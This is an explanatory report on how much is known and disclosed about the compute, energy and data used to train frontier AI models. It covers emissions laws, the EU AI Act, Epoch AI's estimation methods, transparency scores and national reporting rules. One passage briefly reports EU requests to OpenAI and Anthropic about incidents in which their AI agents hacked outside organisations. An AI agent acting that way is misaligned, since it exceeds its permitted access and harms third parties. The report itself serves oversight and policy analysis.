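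California now requires large companies to report some of their greenhouse gas emissions. Its Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) covers American companies that do business in the state and have revenues above $1 billion. Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026) reports that about 2,500 companies fall under the law, including the large AI developers. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, set a deadline of 10 November 2026 for the first reports, according to its *Corporate Disclosure of Climate Data*. These reports cover Scope 1 emissions, from fuel a company burns itself, and Scope 2 emissions, from the electricity and other energy it buys.

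Public sources are less clear about who filed. Marketplace reported who had to file but not which AI companies had done so, in coverage first broadcast six days after the deadline. A filing may also contain no figures. Guidance from November 2025 let companies that weren't collecting emissions data in December 2024 send a letter saying so for the first year, according to *CARB Provides Updated Guidance on California Climate-Reporting Laws*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel.

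A federal appeals court ruling just before the deadline may matter more than the missing names. It let the Scope 1 and 2 reports go ahead but halted enforcement of Scope 3 (Mirza, 2026, *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision*). Scope 3 covers emissions by suppliers and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, so much of the pollution from training their models may belong in Scope 3, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of the Bloomberg article. Their California reports could therefore be accurate but leave out most of what people want to know. The electricity would appear in the cloud companies' Scope 2 totals, combined with every other customer's.

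SpaceX's AI business, by contrast, runs its own Colossus data centres near Memphis, partly on gas turbines. If SpaceX owns and operates the turbines, their emissions count as its Scope 1 emissions. Disclosures under the current California rules could therefore reveal more about a developer that builds its own power supply than about one that rents chips, even if the two train identical models.

The United Nations has asked AI companies for much more. On 23 June 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which calls on them to publish their carbon, water and land footprints and to run all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030. UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) lists comparability across companies among the initiative's aims. PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency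 on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary. Comparability would also need common rules on what to count, starting with training, which Google's and Mistral's studies treat differently.

### Matching a meter to a model

None of these schemes would show how much electricity was used to train a particular model, even if every operator answered honestly. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre runs at 80% of capacity and reports 700 gigawatt-hours for the year. A training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B would account for 5% of that, or 35 gigawatt-hours. If the developer declared 70 gigawatt-hours instead, the figure would still be consistent with the annual total.

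To assign electricity to a model, an analyst needs workload records that show which job ran on which chips and when, and a rule for dividing the electricity that no job used directly. For example, Meta trained the 405B model on up to 16,384 chips in a cluster of about 24,000, so the analyst has to decide whether the model's footprint includes any spare chips that sat idle. People interviewed by Marketplace complained of a similar problem with company-wide emissions reports, which have no line for AI, so readers cannot separate its emissions from those of video streaming.

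When a developer calculates a model's electricity use by multiplying its own count of chip-hours by 700 watts, any error in the count carries over to the electricity figure. Developers are asked to report a model's energy use on the AI Act's documentation form, but a figure calculated this way adds no evidence independent of that count.

A meter reading for the right building and dates would help an inspector check the declared chip-hours. In the Llama example, 35 gigawatt-hours divided by 30.84 million chip-hours is 1.13 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. If Meta had declared only 15 million chip-hours, the same reading would give 2.3. Those servers can draw at most about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, so the inspector would know that other equipment had been running. But if Meta had declared 10% too few chip-hours, the result would be a plausible 1.26, and the inspector would miss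 the shortfall.

That check needs meter readings for one hall over 78 days, while the official schemes use yearly totals. When a developer rents its chips, the readings and the workload records may belong to different companies. This makes them harder to combine, but it also means a developer who falsified its logs would need the data centre's help to falsify the meter readings.

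## What developers publish, what they withhold, and what outsiders estimate

Companies rarely release meter readings or workload records, so what the public knows about a model's inputs depends mostly on what its developer chooses to publish. Developers publish very little about the leading models. In December 2026, Ritchie published a timeline of leading AI models that marked the source of each compute figure. No developer had directly reported a figure for any of these models, and almost none of the leading models from the past year had even a rough outside estimate.

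About half of all notable models have a compute figure. Most of these figures are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, which Bachler and co-authors warn can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. The models without a figure are mainly frontier models, which makes trends hard to identify. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Other developers may have used more compute since then without outsiders being able to tell.

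Developers often don't disclose even the type of chip they used for training. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the documentation of nearly 4,000 of the most downloaded open models and found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40%. The true share is probably higher, because their software treated a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence of the training hardware, and some pages may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the model. Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for just 38% of the closed models it lists.

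### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of what companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Nine of the questions cover compute, including the energy, carbon and water used in the final training run.

| Company | Overall score | How it got its data | Size and make-up of data | Compute, energy and water |
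|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 31% | 15% | 26% |

Google and xAI each earned only one compute point, for disclosing that they train on their own chips. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute, energy and water used in the final training run. The developers of the models that probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it.

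Two researchers independently answered each question for each company and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. The index measures whether a company gives an answer, and nobody checks whether the answer is true. A company can also earn a point by saying it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it.

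The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Much of the 2025 drop may come from a harder test, since 55 of the 100 questions were new and only 9 were unchanged. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and energy use of 570 to 760 megawatt-hours for its 2024 flagship model, and gave no such figures in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late enough to draw scrutiny from British lawmakers.

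The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company told the researchers it was too busy, and another told them it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

The scores cover models from the first half of 2025, before the EU began enforcing its rules on training-data summaries. Scores for data would probably be higher in a new round, though the largest developers' summaries contained little detail. There has been no comparable change for compute.

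### Why companies keep the figures back

In September 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie points out that both companies already calculate training compute for regulators, so the work of calculating it can't be what stops them from publishing it.

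OpenAI cited two other reasons, competition and safety, for leaving GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data out of its 2023 technical report on the model.

Disclosing a model's training compute harms its developer competitively, because rivals can combine the figure with public benchmark scores to work out how efficient the developer's methods were. If a company learned that a competitor had matched its best model with a tenth of the compute, it would know that much better methods existed and were worth looking for. But developers release such information when it suits them. DeepSeek published the chip-hours for V3, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, and Anthropic volunteered that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A compute total also reveals much less than the model's design or data mix would.

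Security is a weaker reason for withholding these figures. A FLOP count would not help someone steal a model's weights, and large data centres are visible from space. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security when they decline to answer some questions, yet both describe how they protect their weights from theft, which seems more sensitive. OpenAI made a broader safety argument, that publishing details of a powerful model could help others build one. That is a fair reason to withhold a full training recipe, but total compute or electricity use reveals very little of it.

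The risk of lawsuits probably explains much of the secrecy about training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a list of sources could help future plaintiffs. IBM was the only company in the index to name the sources of its licensed data, and it advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with models "trained on pirated data". Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers may also not want to admit that they all rely on much the same public text. Neither motive explains why companies withhold compute and energy figures, which don't reveal whose work was used in training.

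Investors give AI companies reasons to publish some figures and withhold others. Companies like to show investors how much computing power they have, and OpenAI has published the total electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. They disclose much less about what a particular model cost. IBM and Writer were the only companies in the index to give a figure, at about $10 million and $7 million to $8 million respectively. For a leading developer, that figure would help investors judge whether a model had earned back its cost, and it might show that the model had not.

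Some developers may also lack the figures or be unable to share them. A company that rents its chips may depend on the cloud provider for energy data, and its contract may forbid publication. Developers can score points on the index by explaining such constraints, but Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine compute questions.

Another objection is that companies' FLOP figures wouldn't be consistent, as Kevin Lacker predicted in a comment on Ritchie's article. Companies do count compute differently, but the inconsistency is small compared with the current uncertainty. In the earlier example of a model near the EU threshold, the broadest count was about six times the narrowest, while outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. A company can also state in a sentence or two what it counted, as DeepSeek did.

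The simplest explanation for why developers withhold information is that nobody makes them publish it. Wan and colleagues found that scores for disclosing compute ranged from 0% to 100% among companies facing many of the same lawsuits and competitors, and concluded that company choice matters more than outside pressure. Business customers seem to give developers some reason to publish, because they take on part of the risk when they build on a model and want to know what went into it. Many large developers published their EU data summaries only when fines were about to begin, which suggests that compulsion also matters.

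### Coarser, later or confidential figures

Most of the legitimate objections apply to exact figures published at launch. A developer could avoid much of the harm by publishing a less precise figure, such as a range of 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The range would hide small efficiency gains from rivals and still be far narrower than most outside estimates.

A threefold range is about as wide as a year's progress in algorithmic efficiency, so comparing two models released six months apart would reveal little about whether compute or better methods accounted for the difference between them. The trend over several years would still be clear.

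Developers can also protect themselves by delaying publication, because an exact figure published a year late would describe methods that the field had already improved on considerably. Researchers could use it to study what drives progress, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

Confidential reporting gives a regulator the exact number immediately without revealing it to rivals. It leaves the public and independent researchers no better informed, unless someone who has seen the figures can describe them. The evaluator METR has done something like this with a redacted assessment of a company's compute. A sensible rule might combine these options by requiring developers to give a regulator exact figures immediately, publish a range at launch, and publish the exact total a year or two later.

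Confidentiality is harder to justify for energy use than for training compute. A model's total electricity use reveals less about its developer's methods than its FLOP count does, because electricity use also depends on the chips and the data center.

### How Epoch AI estimates a model's compute

When a developer publishes no total, Epoch AI tries to reconstruct one. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes its methods, which start from the two formulas explained earlier. If the number of parameters and training tokens is public, Epoch multiplies them by six. It prefers this to counting chip time, because outsiders usually have to guess how much of a chip's peak speed a developer achieved. (Erben and colleagues recommended the reverse for regulators, who can demand the chip records.)

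Epoch's worked example of the hardware method is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for a day. It gave neither the number format nor the utilisation. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%:

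2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A utilisation of 50% would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10^22. The number format matters more, because the V100's peak in 32-bit arithmetic is only about 15.7 trillion operations per second. At that peak, the same chip time would give 1.0 × 10^21, an eighth of Epoch's figure. OpenAI could have resolved this uncertainty by stating the format in its blog post.

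If only the cost of a training run is public, an analyst can estimate the compute by dividing the cost by a price per chip-hour and multiplying by the chip's speed. IBM put the final pre-training run of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $2 million. At $2 an hour, $2 million buys 1 million H100 hours, or about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 400 trillion operations per second. But $2 is a rental price, and a company that owns its chips may pay half as much per hour, which would double the estimate.

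Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores only as a last resort. It takes models with known compute, fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and uses the curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the scores of a model whose compute is unknown. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier. But each curve assumes a certain level of efficiency. If Epoch fitted the curves to models from 2024 and applied them to one from 2026, and efficiency had risen 2.8-fold a year in between, the estimate would be about eight times too high. Epoch reduces this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency, but if a developer is secretive, Epoch has to guess which models those are.

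Estimates made from benchmark scores also can't show whether progress comes from compute or know-how, because they are calculated by assuming how compute affects scores. Epoch labels these estimates so that researchers can leave them out of studies of that question.

Epoch rates its confidence in each model's figures, and each rating corresponds to a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. For example, it estimates that GPT-4's training compute was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half that of Llama 3.1 405B. This estimate is based on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run, and Epoch rates it "Speculative".

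| Rating | Possible error either way | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 |

All three ranges include the EU's threshold of 10^25, so such a model could be on either side of it even with Epoch's highest rating. The two wider ranges also include 10^26. However, Epoch may know a model's compute more precisely than the rating suggests, because each rating covers compute, parameter count and dataset size together and reflects whichever is most uncertain.

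These uncertainties also affect forecasts. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models suggests that the projection could be too high. Nobody can check this, because the projection covers only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate.

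### Estimating a whole company's chips

Outsiders can estimate a company's computing capacity better than the computing used for a single model, because sales, buildings and bills give evidence of the company's chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the database Epoch launched in September 2026, which covers the computing capacity available to five leading developers for both research and serving customers. The figures below, for the end of 2025, come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

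| Developer | Best estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
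| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements, a stock exchange prospectus and satellite images |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch thought these figures were much more likely to cover only the computing equipment than whole buildings. After allowing for rounding and other errors, it used 1.95 gigawatts for the end of 2025.

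The next step is to divide the 1,950 megawatts by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. OpenAI's power would therefore supply 1.34 million H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work of 2.36 million H100s. Epoch assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, which gave the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

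Spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch estimated OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of the year, divided it by typical prices per chip-hour, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates agree closely, which is reassuring because they use different evidence. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

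The evidence on Anthropic conflicts more. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending at only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference. The best independent evidence comes from a single Amazon campus in Indiana, where Epoch estimates that Anthropic had use of about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

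### Satellites and company accounts

Satellite images help with estimates like the one for Indiana. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate how much power a data centre's chips could draw by counting and measuring the cooling equipment outside. Building permits can give the planned capacity and the dates. Successive satellite images show when a new hall was ready, and Epoch used them to judge that xAI's Colossus 2 site still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026.

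Stock exchange filings can be even better, because executives face legal penalties for misleading investors. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, stated in its May 2026 prospectus that Colossus 1 and 2 together provided about 1 gigawatt. This disclosure is one reason SpaceXAI has the narrowest range in the table.

The accounts were less informative about rented chips because SpaceX combined its cloud bills with other infrastructure costs, which rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025. Epoch could infer only that the company probably spent $1 billion to $2 billion a year on cloud computing. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100-equivalents year-round.

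Outsiders can estimate the world's total AI compute from chip sales, though some of the chips may still be in warehouses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI would have had 10% to 15% of the compute in operation, and the five developers together probably less than half.

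The number of chips Google or Meta owns doesn't show how many its AI lab can use. Google's finance chief said around half of the company's AI computing went to its cloud business. That half includes some of DeepMind's work, however, and the other half includes advertising and search. Meta also uses many of its chips to recommend posts and choose advertisements. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the Meta lab's share "vibe-sy".

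### Why capacity doesn't reveal a model's compute

All this evidence shows roughly how much computing capacity a company has and how much it spends. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported, for instance, that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. But the evidence can't show which model used the chips, or even which company. In May 2026, for example, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and a satellite image wouldn't show which company was using the chips.

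The estimates also count the chips that were available, and Epoch AI doesn't model how many sat idle. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting that work differently could change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

A bigger difficulty is that leading companies now have far more capacity than a threshold-sized run needs. Epoch thinks OpenAI used about half of its 2025 capacity, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, for research and training. At 400 trillion operations per second each, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over three days. Over 90 days they could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for one training run of that size, 27 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or thousands of small experiments.

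An estimate of capacity can therefore expose some exaggerated claims. If OpenAI had announced that it used 10^28 FLOP in a 90-day run at the end of 2025, outsiders could have rejected the figure, because its whole fleet could have performed only about half that much computation in that time. But if it had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^25, outsiders could not have detected the difference from satellite images or annual reports, because the missing computation would have amounted to about a week of its research capacity.

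## Laws that require developers to report

A government can order a developer to hand over figures that outsiders can't work out, and fine it for lying, but few governments have tried. A law can use training compute as a threshold to decide which developers have duties, or it can make developers report how much they used. Most laws on advanced AI only set a threshold. The EU's AI Act does both, and also covers data and energy.

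| Law | Who must report | Compute, data or energy figures | Who receives them, and when | Public? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Compute | European Commission, within two weeks | No | AI Office |
| EU documentation | Developers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | Compute, training time, data, energy | AI Office, on request | No | AI Office |
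| US executive order (revoked in 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations, owners of very large clusters | Clusters' computing power | Commerce Department, quarterly under a proposed rule | No | Commerce Department |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | None | – | Safety documents only | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers above 10^26 operations | None | – | Safety documents only | State regulators |
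| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Apparently none | – | Safety documents only | Independent auditors from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | None specified | Science ministry receives safety results | No | Science ministry |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public | Data, and reportedly computing resources | Internet regulator, before launch | No | Internet regulator |

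### The EU's two thresholds

The lower of the EU's two thresholds, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, indicates that a model may be general-purpose. The European Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that meets both criteria may still not be general-purpose, such as one that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. An unusually versatile model can also count as general-purpose even if it took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

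The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU market or society. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is about as capable or influential as models above the threshold.

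A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate their chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. The model in the earlier example needs 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and reaches 1.01 × 10^25 with reinforcement learning. If its developer planned both stages from the start, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of estimating that total, even though pre-training alone would not cross the threshold. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute in case the total rises.

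In the notification, the developer states the compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite the compute, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If a developer doesn't send a notification, the Commission can still designate the model and impose a fine.

This is the only input figure that EU regulators get without asking, apart from the very wide ranges in the public training-data summary. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list shows roughly which models passed 10^25, but not by how much.

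### The documentation form

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what developers must document about a general-purpose model, including the amount of training data and the compute, time and energy used in training, but not water use. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* puts these requirements into a form. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments, drafted by independent experts, that gives developers who follow it a simple way to show that they comply with the Act.

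The form gives the EU's AI Office more precise figures than it gives national authorities. For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculations in earlier sections would fill it in roughly like this:

| Field | What the AI Office could see | What national authorities could see |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Training time | 78 days, and 1.3 million H100-days | 1 to 3 months |
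| Training data | 1.6 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens |
| Energy for training | 35,000 megawatt-hours | 35,000 megawatt-hours |
| Parameters | 4.05 × 10^11 | 100 billion to 500 billion |

(This is only an illustration. Meta declined to sign the Code, and the deadline for models as old as this one is August 2027.)

The developer also describes how it measured compute and energy, how it obtained and filtered the data, and how much compute the finished model needs for a standard task. Companies that build products on the model get the range its size falls in and some information about the data, but not the figures for compute, training time or energy.

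Energy is the weakest of these fields, because developers can estimate it from compute instead of metering it. A developer can also write "N/A" if a cloud company or chip supplier hasn't provided critical information, as long as it says what is missing. A large developer seems unlikely to need this exception, since anyone who knows the number of chip-hours and the type of chip can make a rough estimate.

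The AI Office could use the form to check whether a developer's figures are consistent. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by 1.3 million chip-days gives about 340 trillion operations per second, or 34% of an H100's peak, which is plausible. But the form requires only one significant figure for chip-days. An entry of "1 million" could mean anything from 950,000 to 1.5 million, so the implied utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 47%. A developer could also halve the figures it reports for compute, chip-days and energy and still pass the check.

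The bigger limitation is that the developer keeps the form and sends nothing until the AI Office asks. The developer must complete the form by the time it releases the model and keep each version until ten years after the release. Oliver and Bommasani explain that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities must go through the AI Office, and all recipients must keep the information confidential. An official who only wanted to track the compute of every leading model might struggle to justify the requests.

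Developers of open-source models don't have to complete the form unless the model poses systemic risk. The duty to document begins when a developer places a model on the EU market, so a company may never have to complete the form for a model it uses only internally.

### What the AI Office has asked for

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The fines also apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, so a developer could be fined for giving a false compute figure.

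The Office first used these powers on 1 September, when it sent requests about safety and copyright to more than 30 companies. It aimed the copyright questions especially at companies that hadn't published training-data summaries or joined voluntary talks with the Office, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must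 remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

None of these accounts mentions a request for compute or energy figures. The notifications don't seem to have made any figures public either, since Ritchie's December timeline contained no compute figure for a leading model that came directly from its developer. Developers should have been sending notifications since August 2025, so the AI Office may hold some figures in confidence.

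The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, does not seem to have changed this system. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, until December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. According to the European Commission's summary, the original proposal would also have given the AI Office more control over products built on general-purpose models. The summary mentioned no change to the 10^25 threshold or to what developers must document about compute. The Office's powers over developers began on schedule.

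### The American duty that disappeared

The United States also briefly required developers to report. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests.

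The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. The duty to report clusters may have been the more useful of the two, because an inspector can find a building and count its chips much more easily than reconstruct a finished training run.

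In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have declared any training run or cluster they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds, then answered the department's questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or roughly 330 hours each. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule. The Biden administration had said in early 2024 that it was already making developers report, but it published none of their figures.

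The federal government became much more involved with leading models in 2026, but mostly in secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's new arrangements a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration hasn't released the framework behind them. Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers or whether developers have to declare their compute. According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities but otherwise kept to a voluntary approach.

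### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Size determines which developers have duties under these laws, but the laws don't seem to require anyone to report a compute, data or energy figure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When a developer releases a model above the threshold, it must publish a report that covers such things as the model's languages and intended uses. The report doesn't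 have to include training compute, energy use or the amount of data. (The state's separate law on training data, AB 2013, asks for descriptions of the datasets.)

Under SB 53, each company calculates its own training compute and decides whether it has passed 10^26 FLOP, and it doesn't have to show anyone the figure or the calculation. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which implies that it could release them without the report required above that threshold, and California has no routine way to check that claim.

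New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses much the same definitions. New York has already opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reported in November 2026, so the state will at least know which companies consider themselves covered. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a model had crossed a compute threshold, but it isn't clear whether the audits must include this check.

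### Proposals in Washington

Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in March. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to require information on the computing power used to train and run a model. Developers would also have to summarise the sources of their training data and broadly describe its size and composition. The bill does not list energy use among the required information.

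The bill would cover a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or offers a model that performs well at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public welfare. A leading developer would struggle to avoid all of these criteria by training a slightly smaller model. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

The FTC would decide which information to publish. Companies could redact information to protect security or comply with federal law, but they would have to justify each redaction. The bill doesn't list trade secrets as a separate reason. The FTC would have a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later, so the first figures might not appear until about 15 months after the bill became law. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, the bill relies on the FTC's existing penalties and creates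 no new ones.

In September, four senators from both parties announced another transparency bill that the FTC would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A different Senate bill from the same day would create an AI Safety Board that could impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

An October 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would require large developers to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). ARI had set out a detailed version of this idea in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Under that version, developers would report confidentially every quarter on the share of compute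 they devoted to autonomous AI work in each of several categories of research and development. They would have to report any major change within four business days.

This would give the government information that it can't get from a model's training compute. A company might train only modest models while AI agents used most of its chips to run experiments, and officials would want to know about that early. ARI prefers the share of compute to measures such as the number of researchers the AI has replaced, because an auditor can check it. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for honest mistakes that they correct.

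The August blueprint would cover only companies that have both used more than 10^26 FLOP on a single model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company could avoid the duty by keeping every run below 10^26 FLOP, even if it spent billions. ARI acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure and would have the regulator review the threshold regularly.

### South Korea and China

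South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A government decree under the Act sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, above which developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. As in the American states, compute determines who has to report, but the law doesn't specifically require developers to report the compute figure. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

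In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must register with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion. The rule has no compute threshold. On the application form, the regulator reportedly asks for the computing resources used in training and the size and sources of the training data. It publishes the names of the services it approves but not their applications.

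China's rules on data are unusually specific. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should not use a source if a check finds that more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Evaluators must also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. The developer can do this evaluation itself or hire someone else to do it. The regulator tests the model before approving the service, but these tests concentrate on the model's answers on politically sensitive subjects and would reveal little about compute.

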